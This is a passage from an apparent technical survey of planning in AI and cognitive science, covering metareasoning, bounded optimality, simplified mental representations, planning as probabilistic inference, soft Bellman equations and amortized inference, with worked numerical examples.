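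In the last stage, the system had to learn the right order of subgoals by reinforcement learning, with a single reward for completing the whole sequence. Ordinary reinforcement learning started from the same pretrained model but chose one action at a time. It succeeded by chance about once in a million attempts and learned nothing in a million episodes. In the new method, which Kobayashi and colleagues call internal reinforcement learning, a policy chooses a code, and the controller stays on until the metacontroller's switch signals a change. If each code led reliably to one of the four subgoals, a random sequence of six codes would be right once in 4,096 attempts. The policy learned to complete the test task at a high rate in both environments.

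A version that could switch controllers at every step also succeeded fairly often at first, but did not improve with practice. Longer actions therefore helped the policy learn which choices had earned the reward, as well as helping it explore. When the researchers trained the metacontroller and the sequence model together instead of keeping the model fixed, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start, and reinforcement learning failed. This is good evidence that the model had already learned something close to the subgoals when it was trained only to predict.

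The experimenters still built in a good deal:

- They constructed every task from a small set of reusable subgoals, and the experts in the training data pursued exactly those subgoals.
- They designed the switch that keeps a controller on. It belongs to the metacontroller, so the original model may not have a stopping rule of its own.
- They let the metacontroller see the whole record, including the future, while it learned to recognize subgoals.
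- They trained the metacontroller on especially clean demonstrations, because it found subgoals less well in noisy ones.
- They chose its settings according to how well reinforcement learning later performed on the test task.

Kobayashi and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models trained to predict can form plans. The results are stronger evidence for sub-policies, one of the three parts of an option. During reinforcement learning, the new policy found the right order of subgoals by trial and error. The experiments did not test whether it or the sequence model compared the predicted consequences of different orders.

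They could check the subgoals they found against the list of colours that defined the tasks. Nobody has such a list for a language model that is writing a long program. The semi-Markov Bellman equation determines how an agent should use whatever options it has, but a researcher looking for subgoals in that model must first decide what counts as a good one. The criteria give different answers even for a five-cell corridor.

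## How long to plan and what to plan about, from the 1990s

Even an agent with good options has to decide how long to plan before it acts. An ordinary MDP doesn't help with this decision, because it penalizes actions but not thinking. In the tiger problem, the agent lost reward each time it listened for a growl, but not when it updated its beliefs. Real planners have to limit their thinking. The computer Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second when it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives Kasparov's rate as three positions a second.

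Metareasoning is reasoning about which thoughts to have and when to stop. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to Ronald Howard, who worked out in 1966 how much information about the world is worth to a decision maker. Two years later, Matheson applied Howard's theory to computations, and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess.

### What a thought is worth

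Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions. Action A is worth 5, and action B is worth either 0 or 8 with equal probability. The agent could find out which by thinking. If it chooses now, it takes A, because B is worth only 4 on average. If it thinks first, half the time it finds that B is worth 8 and switches, and otherwise it keeps A. It then gets 6.5 on average, so finding out is worth 1.5 minus whatever the agent loses by thinking.

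This quantity, the value of computation, is how much further thinking is expected to improve a decision, minus what the agent loses by thinking longer. A thought that can't change the decision is worthless, however much the agent learns from it. For example, if B were worth either 0 or 4, finding out which wouldn't change the decision.

*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) applied the idea to the board game Othello. Their program estimated the value of each possible search step and took the most valuable one first. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method for such games, while expanding far fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine. To make the estimates quick to compute, Russell and Wefald valued each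 step as if it were the last one before choosing a move, an assumption they showed doesn't hold in general.

### When one look changes nothing

Now suppose that B is the sum of two unknown parts, each worth 0 or 3 with equal chance. B is worth 3 on average, so the agent would choose A. Looking at only one part can't change that choice, because even if that part is 3, B is worth only 4.5 on average. An agent that treats each look as its last will therefore never look. But a quarter of the time, two looks would reveal that B is worth 6, which is 1 more than A, so the two looks together are worth 0.25 on average, before costs.

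The agent can stop after one look if the first part is 0, so it makes 1.5 looks on average. Looking is worthwhile as long as each look subtracts less than 1/6 from the agent's utility.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best possible policy also keeps computing, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. Stopping too early is a serious problem in a task that Callaway and colleagues used. An agent has to predict, say, whether a share price will rise or fall, and each computation gives it one piece of noisy evidence. A second piece can at most cancel the first and leave the agent undecided, so it can't lead to a better choice on its own. The one-step agent therefore stops after the first piece, however small the penalty for computing. *Selecting Computations* (2014), a later version of Hay and colleagues' paper, describes the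 same problem, which arises once no single computation can change the choice.

The one-step rule is optimal if each computation brings less improvement than the one before. For other cases, Hay and colleagues suggested a less short-sighted rule, which accounts for any number of computations, as long as they all concern the same action. It would solve the two-part example, since both looks concern B.

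### Thinking as a decision process

Whether to take a first look depends on what the agent would do after seeing the result, and dynamic programming was designed for decisions that depend on later decisions. A meta-level MDP applies it to thinking:

- The states are the agent's beliefs about what its actions are worth.
- The actions are computations, plus one that stops thinking and acts.
- The transition probabilities describe how each computation may change the beliefs.
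- Each computation has a cost, and stopping gives the expected worth of the action that then looks best.

If U(b) is the worth of stopping with belief b, the Bellman equation becomes

V(b) = max{U(b), max over c of [Σ P(b′ | b, c) V(b′) − cost(c)]},

where c runs over the computations and the sum runs over the beliefs b′ that c may produce. In the two-part example, with a cost of 0.1 per look, it gives these values:

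| What the agent knows about B | Stop now | Look again |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5.1 |
| One part is 0 | 5 | 4.9 |
| One part is 3 | 5 | 5.4 |

The single-round tiger problem has the same form, with listening in place of thinking.

Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Here that is 0.25/0.1, or 2.5 looks. A single decision can take many more. Suppose an agent is comparing an action that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and it can simulate the second. Successes and failures may keep cancelling out, like growls from alternate sides. If each simulation's cost is low enough, the agent should run another whenever this happens, even if the total cost ends up exceeding what the decision is worth.

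Which action the agent should think about first also depends on the alternatives. In another of their examples, action 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, action 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and looking at either one reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. The agent should look at action 1 first if there is also a safe action worth 0, but at action 2 first if the safe action is worth 1. A rule that scores each action using only what the agent knows about that action can't make this switch. This is a further reason to doubt that methods designed for slot machines, such as the selection rule in UCT, are right for choosing simulations. Those methods also lack a rule for when to stop. Hay and colleagues' selection rules did better than the slot-machine rule in the game of Go.

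Solving a meta-level MDP exactly is rarely feasible because there are so many possible beliefs, so Callaway and colleagues had an agent learn an approximation. They reasoned that the benefit of a computation lies between its one-step value, which ignores later computations, and the value of perfect information, which assumes that the agent will find out everything. Their method learns how to weight these estimates and the penalty for computing. In the prediction task, it came within about 5% of the best possible result at every penalty level they tried, and it did 20% better on average than the one-step rule. Oh and Gobet (2025) report in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* that De Sabbata and colleagues have since trained language models with a reward of this kind.

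People may limit their thinking by combining planning with habit. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model called plan-until-habit, in which a person searches a few steps ahead and then relies on habitual values for everything beyond. The person searches further along a sequence of actions only if the result might change the decision enough to justify the delay. The model reproduces the effect of time pressure on how deeply people plan. But Kuperwajs and colleagues found only a few theories that derive human planning from an optimal solution to the meta-level problem.

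### The regress

Working out the value of a thought also takes computation. To use its time perfectly, an agent would therefore have to decide whether that calculation is worthwhile, then whether making that decision is worthwhile, and so on without end. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, argues that perfect metareasoning would often be worse than none, because the agent would reach the same solution after more computation. A small amount of rough metareasoning may do better than either. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, had already treated the division of time between choosing computations and carrying them out as an optimization problem.

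In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin and colleagues (2015) determined how much harder metareasoning is than planning for MDPs. In their model, an agent has a program, called the solver, that solves the MDP. At each step, the agent either follows the solver's current recommendation or waits while the solver executes one more instruction. Waiting can carry a penalty, and the world may change in the meantime, as when wind pushes a drone off course. The state of the combined problem consists of the state of the world and the solver's exact internal configuration.

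Lin and colleagues proved that the time needed to solve the combined problem is at most polynomial in the time the solver needs for the original MDP. They assumed that:

- the solver is deterministic and always finishes;
- the agent can pause it after any instruction and quickly read off a recommended action;
- the agent thinks only while it waits, never while it acts;
- the agent knows in advance how the solver will get from each configuration to the next.

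The proof runs the solver to the end, records every configuration it passes through and builds the combined MDP from that record. A problem with 1,000 states and a solver that takes a million instructions would give about a billion combined states. This growth is polynomial, but the construction is useless to an agent with limited time, which would have to solve the whole problem before finding out whether planning was worth the time. Lin and colleagues themselves call optimal metareasoning impractical and acknowledge that dividing time between planning and metareasoning leads to an infinite regress.

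They therefore built a one-step method that took little compute. It assumes that the next round of thinking will improve the agent's estimates by no more than the last round did. They tested it in a 100-by-100 grid with strong winds. In the simplest version, the agent's initial policy could be more than ten times worse than the optimal one, and the method beat every fixed schedule of thinking that they tried. It did poorly in a version where the wind carried the agent away from the goal while it thought. In that version, thinking for one to three steps at the start and never again was close to optimal. Predicting the effect of several rounds of thinking made the results worse, because the errors accumulated.

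### Judging the program

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by judging the agent's whole program instead of each thought. For a machine M and a set of environments E, a bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over all the programs that M can run, and V is the average result in the world, including the effect of any delay.

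Their example is chess under tournament rules. A program that searches the game to the end would find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and would lose on time. But only finitely many programs fit in a computer with eight megabytes of memory, and at least one of them must have the best expected score. That program may or may not do metareasoning, but its score already reflects any time this takes, so there is no further level of reasoning to consider.

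Russell and Subramanian found provably best programs for some simple machines, though nobody knows the best program for chess. In one small example, a machine has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is 8 seconds away, the machine should run the slowest rule. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest rule has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected quality is 0.21. The five-second rule has an expected quality of 0.25, and no sequence of the rules does better. The designer works this out in advance, so the machine doesn't have to decide how long to think.

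They also constructed a universal program, which runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. If a signal announces the deadline, this program, running on a machine four times as fast, always has an answer at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual deadlines.

The computer scientist Sanmay Das thinks bounded optimality is the right goal for designing agents but sees two difficulties. It isn't obvious which problems the designer should expect the agent to face, and finding the best program for a given set of problems is itself intractable. This moves the regress from the agent to its designer, which is an improvement if the design work happens once and the agent makes many decisions. Training a neural network similarly uses computation up front that serves many later decisions, although nothing guarantees that training finds the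 best network.

Bounded optimality doesn't require an agent to plan. Russell and Subramanian start from what an agent does and leave open whether it thinks. In the corridor, if the reward never moves, a table listing "right" for four cells is bounded-optimal on any machine that can store it and look up moves in time. A proof that a network makes the best possible use of its hardware therefore would not show whether it looks ahead.

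### What to leave out

An agent can also save computation by planning with a simplified version of its task. Someone overtaking a car has to consider that car and any car in the passing lane, but can ignore one parked at the roadside. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a simplified version a construal. They describe a task as a set of cause-effect relations, such as "walking into the couch stops you", and a construal c is any subset of them. The planner finds the best plan π_c for the world as the construal describes it, then carries it out in the real world. The value of the construal is

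VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where U(π_c) is the real utility of the plan and |c| is the number of relations in the construal.

Suppose that a walker can take a left-hand path of 10 steps or a right-hand path of 14. A fence blocks the left-hand path, and anyone who discovers it on the way needs 20 steps in all. There is also a bench, which is in nobody's way. If each step costs 1, the possible construals have these values:

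| Construal | Path chosen | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Left | −20 |
| Bench | Left | −21 |
| Fence | Right | −15 |
| Fence and bench | Right | −16 |

The walker should consider the fence when planning and ignore the bench. If considering each relation added the equivalent of 7 steps, the walker would do better to ignore fences too and occasionally walk into one.

To test whether people simplify in this way, Ho and colleagues had them move a dot through mazes on a screen. In the first experiment, 161 participants each completed twelve mazes with seven obstacles in different arrangements. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The theory gave each obstacle a probability of being in the participant's construal. When this probability was one standard deviation higher, awareness was 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In another experiment, with 162 participants,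 the obstacles vanished at the first move, so people had to plan the whole route in advance. The effect in that experiment was 0.115.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people simply remember the obstacles they pass by designing mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. They showed 78 participants pairs of obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The theory predicted which obstacles participants would recall correctly and how confident they would be. Two control groups answered the same questions without having planned. In one, 88 people had looked at the mazes only as patterns, and in the other, 80 people had followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. Controlling for what these groups remembered reduced the theory's coefficient for accuracy only from 0.65 to 0.58, but the coefficient for confidence fell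 from 0.10 to 0.04. Seeing the maze and moving through it therefore explain little of the effect on accuracy but more than half of the effect on confidence, though the theory still improved the predictions of both.

People might instead search the full maze and remember whichever obstacles the search runs into, which is harder to rule out. Ho and colleagues compared their construal theory with ten other predictors, including two search algorithms and various distances. On each of nine measures of memory and attention, leaving out the construal theory worsened the fit the most or second most of any predictor. This is good evidence that something like a construal affects what people attend to, though an untested search algorithm might explain more of it.

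The experiments don't show how people find a good construal, a question Ho and colleagues say was beyond their aims. To calculate their predictions, they listed all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles, solved the maze for each subset by dynamic programming and tested each plan in the full maze. Anyone who could do that could solve the full maze and wouldn't need a construal. The theory specifies which simplification is best but doesn't include a practical procedure for finding it.

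Later work added attentional habits to the theory. In Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a driver picks a construal C in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(VOR(s, C) + H(s, C)),

where H is a bias towards noticing or ignoring certain things. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for instance, might tend to ignore ice. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover the biases from 125 trips each. They had more success with harmless biases, such as ignoring traffic cones, than with dangerous ones, such as ignoring parked cars. The value of noticing a parked car is so high that it usually outweighs the bias, which then leaves little trace in the driving. They also applied the method to traffic scenes recorded on real roads, but the drivers in those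 tests were still artificial agents.

### Choosing a goal

Goals can simplify planning too. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which a player pays to click on locations on a map and reveal their rewards, then picks a route to one of the outermost locations. Each click counts as one planning step. Earlier methods for finding the best clicking strategy considered every location at once, so their running time grew exponentially with the size of the map. Consul and colleagues split the problem into two meta-level MDPs. In the first, the agent chooses a destination by looking only at the destinations' values, and in the second, it plans a route there. The agent can go back to choosing a destination if another one starts to look better.

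This division made it possible to find good strategies for larger maps, and people who learned the strategies did better in tasks that required planning up to eight steps ahead. Consul and colleagues note that the two MDPs are easy to construct when there is a small set of candidate goals. In the game, the candidates are the outermost locations, and the reward at each one determines how good it is. A person choosing a career has no such list, and may not know how much each possibility would matter to her. The method formalizes choosing a goal that serves a given reward, but doesn't explain where the reward and the candidate goals come from.

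### Learning by thinking

Meta-level MDPs treat the result of a computation like an observation, but in standard probability theory a computation can't provide new information. Someone who sees that 391 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 might reasonably give it a 50% chance of being prime. When she works out that it is 17 times 23, the probability drops to 0, although she has observed nothing new about the world. Standard probability theory requires her to assign 0 from the start, because anything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic must have probability 1. An agent that met this requirement would gain nothing from thinking. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

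Sezener treats computations as evidence about the values of actions. The agent starts with a probability distribution over those values, and each computation narrows it, as an outside observation would. This works if someone can specify in advance how likely each result is. In a game, a programmer can estimate this from earlier simulations.

A planning agent must also allow for the thinking it will do later. Suppose that action A is worth 5, and that B leads to a choice between two further actions, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. If the agent will have no time to think after choosing B, it can only guess between the two, so B is worth 4 and A is better. If it will have time to work out both, it can choose the better one. There is a three-in-four chance that at least one is worth 8, so B is worth 6 and is better than A. A chess player short of time has a similar reason to avoid a complicated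 move that she would choose with an hour left. Sezener calls B's value in the first case static and in the second case dynamic. Search algorithms that Sezener based on these values found better actions than most rival methods with the same number of simulations. The values assume either no further thinking or unlimited thinking, while real agents are usually somewhere in between.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a more general theory called logical induction. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises those probabilities as it computes. No efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against them while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it doesn't choose which computation an agent should do next.

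### Making the list

The methods for simplifying a task start from a list someone else has made. Ho and colleagues supply the obstacles, and Consul and colleagues supply the destinations. Choosing from such a list can be very hard, but it is a well-defined problem. Inventing the list is different, as an old puzzle shows. If two opposite corner squares are cut from a plain 8-by-8 board, can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining 62?

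Trying out arrangements could take a very long time, and ignoring some of the squares doesn't help. The problem can be solved by colouring the board like a chessboard. The two removed corners are opposite, so they have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so a full covering is impossible. This simplification replaces the whole board with two numbers. Unlike a construal, which is a subset of the obstacles, it is not a subset of the facts about squares and dominoes, because someone had to think of the colours.

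Ho and colleagues suspect a deep connection between choosing construals and learning structured representations, such as objects and their parts, but leave it to future research. It is also unclear how an agent should decide whether to look for a new idea, because calculating the value of a computation requires a probability for each possible result, and the agent can't list ideas it hasn't had. At best, it could rely on how often such searches have helped before.

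## Planning as probabilistic inference, from the 2000s

An agent that can't observe its state directly uses Bayes' rule to infer it. The agent can also use the rule to choose actions, by assuming that it will succeed and inferring which actions it probably took. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) gave every action a prior probability and then computed how probable each action becomes if the agent reaches its goal within a certain number of steps. *What is value* traces the idea to earlier work by Cooper and Shachter, who replaced reward with a random variable and looked for the decisions that made a desired observation most likely.

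Suppose the agent is in cell 3 of the corridor and has four moves to reach cell 5, and the prior makes left and right equally likely for each move. Of the 16 possible sequences, six succeed, and five of those six start with a move to the right. Given success, the probability that the first move was to the right is 5/6. If the agent has only two moves, this probability is 1.

Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that someone has to fix the number of steps in advance, and that the most probable sequence of actions need not have the highest expected reward. They imagined a clock that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, and counted only the reward at that moment. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the probability of seeing a reward when the clock stops is (1 − γ)V(s), so the policy that maximizes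 this probability also has the highest value. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always goes right from cell 1 earns its reward on the fourth move, and the clock stops there with probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729, which is a tenth of the cell's value.

Their algorithm infers how probable each action was, given that a reward appeared, and changes the policy to match. Starting from a policy of coin tosses, the first update raises the probability of going right in cell 4 to about 0.70. In their experiments, Toussaint and Storkey used a faster version that switches straight to the best action. They showed that, with exact inference, this version is equivalent to policy iteration. In a 100-by-100 maze, it needed less computation than value iteration or policy iteration because it also computed forward from the start and ignored irrelevant states. They acknowledged that the older methods could probably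 do the same.

### The soft Bellman equation

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out what has become the standard form. Each time step t has an optimality variable Oₜ, which is 1 if the step is optimal, with probability

P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)).

The probability that a step is optimal is the exponential of its reward. A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward can be positive. Subtracting the largest reward from every reward ensures this, and doesn't change the answer if the number of steps is fixed. When each move has only one possible result, the probability that every step of a route is optimal is the exponential of the route's total reward. Given that every step is optimal, a route with one more unit of total reward than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

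To get a policy, let Q(s, a) be the logarithm of the probability that every step from now on is optimal, given that the agent takes action a in state s. Let V(s) be the same quantity before the agent has chosen an action. With equal priors on the actions, and leaving out a constant,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the actions. This is the soft Bellman equation. It differs from the exact one only in replacing the maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is close to the maximum when one action is much better than the rest. The policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

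If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises this to 99.995%. Levine shows that the policy maximizes expected reward plus entropy, −Σ π log π, which measures how random the choices are. It therefore solves a slightly different problem from an ordinary MDP. For example, a state with ten actions that all earn nothing has a soft value of log 10, or about 2.3, so the agent may prefer it to a state with a single action worth 1.

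### Control problems that become linear

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, found a class of problems in which a similar equation is easy to solve. The system has passive dynamics p(s′ | s), which describe what happens if the agent does nothing. The agent can replace these with any probabilities u(s′ | s) it likes, as long as it doesn't make an impossible transition possible. In each state it pays a cost q(s) plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

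KL(u‖p) = Σ u(s′ | s) log [u(s′ | s) / p(s′ | s)],

which is zero if the agent changes nothing and grows as u departs from p. If v(s) is the lowest expected total cost from s, and z(s) = exp(−v(s)), the Bellman equation becomes

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′).

The maximum or minimum has disappeared and the equation is linear. In the corridor, with a cost of 1 per move and a coin toss as the passive dynamics, solving four linear equations gives:

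| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 6.46 | 4.97 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| Probability of going right | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The agent goes right less often in cell 1 because bumping into the wall wastes one move, while a wrong step elsewhere wastes two. If each move carries a penalty of 5, it goes right more than 99% of the time in every cell.

Todorov used this method to approximate shortest paths on a map of 190,914 internet routers. It ran about five times as fast as dynamic programming, and rounding its results down gave the exact path lengths. He also converted an ordinary MDP about repairing a machine into this form, and the resulting policy did only 0.9% worse than the optimal policy.

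In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), Kappen, Gómez and Opper showed that solving these control problems is identical to probabilistic inference. The best distribution over trajectories is the passive distribution with each trajectory reweighted by exp(−cost). Kappen's earlier method for continuous systems, path integral control, is a special case. Any inference algorithm can therefore be used as a planner, but inference can be as hard as planning. For a puzzle with only four blocks and six locations, the exact method needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, a popular approximation, failed on larger puzzles, but a slower approximation found a correct plan in every puzzle they tried.

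### A default policy and limited thought

Information-theoretic bounded rationality gives the KL penalty another meaning. An agent has a default policy ρ, such as a habit, and thinking lets it depart from that default. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) puts an upper limit on the divergence, which leads the agent to maximize

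E[U] − (1/α) KL(π‖ρ),

where U is the utility of the action. The solution is π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp(αU(a)). An agent with α = 0 follows its default, and as α grows it approaches perfect rationality. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) lists work in economics, control and reinforcement learning that uses the same formula.

This penalty probably doesn't measure computation. If an agent's default is to choose among eight moves at random, settling on one has a divergence of log 8, or three bits, whether the agent reads the best move from a table or searches for an hour. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) left the connection with computing time and memory to future work, and *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) acknowledged that the exact relationship was still unknown. The formula also doesn't help an agent decide what to think about next,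 as the value of computation does.

### A gamble that inference gets wrong

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that yields 3 or −2 with equal odds. The gamble's expected reward is 0.5, so an agent that maximizes expected reward should refuse it. Conditioning on success instead favors the gamble. The sure reward has a weight of e¹, or 2.72, and the gamble has a weight of (e³ + e⁻²)/2, or 10.11. With equal priors, the posterior probability of choosing the gamble is 10.11/(10.11 + 2.72), or about 0.79.

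The mistake comes from inferring the world's behaviour along with the agent's. If we assume success and learn that the agent gambled, the posterior probability that it won is 0.993. But the agent can't make a fair coin land in its favour by assuming that it will. Levine explains that naive conditioning treats the agent as if it had some control over the dynamics. In Todorov's problems the agent does have that control, so conditioning gives the right answer.

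The repair is to hold the world's transition probabilities fixed and let only the policy change. The agent then looks for the policy whose trajectories are closest, in KL divergence, to the ones that success would imply. The second line of the soft Bellman equation stays the same and the first becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Luck is now averaged before anything is exponentiated, so the gamble has a weight of e^0.5 and a probability of about 0.38. Scaling the rewards up, which should make the agent more decisive, makes naive conditioning worse:

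| Rewards multiplied by | Probability of gambling, naive | Probability of gambling, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.007 |

The repair assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) criticizes using the approach when the agent is still learning them. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1, a second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, but the agent doesn't know which, and all the others give slightly less than 1. An agent with many rounds ahead should try the second action once, since that sacrifices at most 3 and could gain 1 in every later round. But the average of 2 and −2 is 0, so the inference gives that action a low weight. With 100 actions, 98 of them giving 0.9, the agent would take about 245 rounds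 on average to try it. The "posterior" over actions comes from the reward formula and doesn't represent the agent's uncertainty. An agent that planned over its beliefs, as in a POMDP, would account for the value of trying the second action.

### Planning as its own type of inference

The repair looks like a patch on ordinary inference. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, argue that planning is a distinct type of inference. They write each type as an optimization over distributions q of states and actions. All the types use the same term for the world's dynamics and the rewards, and differ only in which entropy they add to it. For each step, with H for entropy:

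- Marginal inference, which adds up the weights of all trajectories, uses H(s′ | s, a) + H(a | s).
- Planning uses only H(s′ | s, a).
- Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference, which picks the single most probable trajectory, uses neither.

Planning's objective includes the entropy of the world's dynamics but not the entropy of the agent's choices. MAP inference leaves out both, which causes a different error. Suppose one action leads to one of ten equally likely rooms, each with a reward of 1, and another action gives a certain reward of 0. Each trajectory into a room has a weight of 0.1 × e, or about 0.27, while the trajectory with no reward has a weight of 1. MAP inference therefore chooses the reward of 0, although the other action is certain to give 1.

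Another common type of inference, marginal MAP, averages over outcomes but picks the whole sequence of actions in advance. An agent rewarded for naming the side a coin landed on always succeeds if it looks at the coin before answering, but only half the time if it fixes its answer beforehand. When the dynamics are deterministic, the agent has nothing to react to, and MAP, marginal MAP and planning give the same result. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that the older types of inference suit only environments with little randomness.

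Their entropy term alone doesn't prevent the bad gamble. They value a policy at (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], where R is the total reward. The gamble is worth 2.31 when λ is 1 and 0.81 when λ is 0.1, and its value approaches the mean of 0.5 only as λ goes to 0. In that limit their method maximizes ordinary expected reward, and for an MDP with few enough states to list, their algorithm is value iteration.

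The new framework is more useful for MDPs too large to list, where it gives an approximate algorithm called value belief propagation. On 5,000 small artificial problems, this algorithm beat even exact versions of the older types of inference when the dynamics were very random, but exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when the dynamics were nearly deterministic. On six sets of problems from a planning competition, it roughly matched the best method on the four with little randomness and clearly beat a strong planner based on marginal MAP on the other two.

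Tolpin (2026) infers a policy instead of a trajectory in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*. Each policy that assigns a single action to each state gets a probability proportional to exp(J), where J is the policy's expected total reward. J averages over chance outcomes before the exponential is applied, so the gamble again gets a probability of 0.38.

Tolpin's method differs from the repaired soft equation when an agent can return to a state. In his example, one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and another earns nothing and returns to the same state half the time. The agent takes the reward with probability 0.55 under the soft equation, because each return brings another entropy bonus, and with probability 0.73 under Tolpin's method, because the policy is drawn at the start and then fixed. He interprets the remaining randomness as uncertainty about what the agent prefers, so a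 small difference in reward means a weak preference. This interpretation is reasonable if the rewards came from someone's rough judgement, but less so if they are exact.

### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of the brain developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It describes preferences as a probability distribution p(o) over observations, so that an animal "expects" to be warm and fed and acts to make this come true. It ranks policies by their expected free energy,

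G(π) = −E[log p(o)] − E[information gained about the hidden state],

and favours those with the lowest G. In the tiger problem, a growl lowers G because it is informative. A POMDP agent listens only if that may lead to a better choice of door, while an active inference agent may also listen when nothing it hears could change its decision.

In 2020, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argued that the information term doesn't follow from the theory's basic principle, because the most natural extension of free energy to future observations discourages exploration. Other critics object that almost any behaviour fits some choice of p(o). The shared vocabulary can also mislead. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) notes that free energy in bounded rationality is formally related to free energy in active inference but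 has a different meaning.

### Amortized inference and its gap

Amortized inference trains a network to output the results of inference, much as amortized planning trains one to output the results of planning. Levine describes a version in which the network is the policy and training adjusts its weights to increase expected reward plus entropy. The updates are nearly the same as in ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, except that the logarithm of the chosen action's probability is subtracted from each reward. Model-free training with an entropy bonus therefore amounts to teaching a network to approximate the results of inference.

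The theory also measures how far the network falls short. If the network gives the distribution q in state s, and the agent follows the ideal policy π* afterwards, its score is

E[Q(s, a)] + H(q) = V(s) − KL(q‖π*).

The shortfall is the KL divergence from the ideal policy. The form of the network's output may make part of it unavoidable. For example, if a car can pass an obstacle on either side, a network that outputs a single bell curve over steering angles can represent only one of the two routes well. The rest is the amortization gap, the difference between the best output of that form for a given state and what the network produces. Chris Cremer, Xuechen Li and David Duvenaud distinguished the two parts in 2018, in work on models of images.

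Suppose a network has to act in Todorov's version of the corridor and in its mirror image, where the goal is on the left. With separate inference in each corridor, the agent would move towards the goal from cell 3 with probability 0.96. If the network can't distinguish the corridors and both occur equally often, its best policy in cell 3 is to move left or right with equal probability. Choosing that one move at random and acting optimally afterwards raises the expected total cost from about 3.3 to 4.3. The amortization gap for that decision is therefore about 1, the cost of a single move. A larger network or more training might close the gap. The agent could also reduce it by running some inference from the network's output, but it would then be planning as it acts.

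This is the closest any of these theories comes to describing a network that plans without search, such as one trained to copy a chess engine's choices. It defines the correct output for every state and the size of any error, but like the Bellman equation, it doesn't predict the steps inside the network. A network that moves right in cell 3 with probability 0.96 has an amortization gap of zero whether it solves the four linear equations or looks the number up.

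The pattern of errors might be more informative than their average size. A network that passes information one cell per layer should fail when the goal is more cells away than it has layers, just as the graph networks with 30 rounds of updates couldn't compute longer paths. A lookup table should fail on positions missing from its training data, even when the goal is close. But neither prediction comes from the theory of inference, and testing them requires a guess about the mechanism.

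## Chess networks trained on the results of search, from 2017

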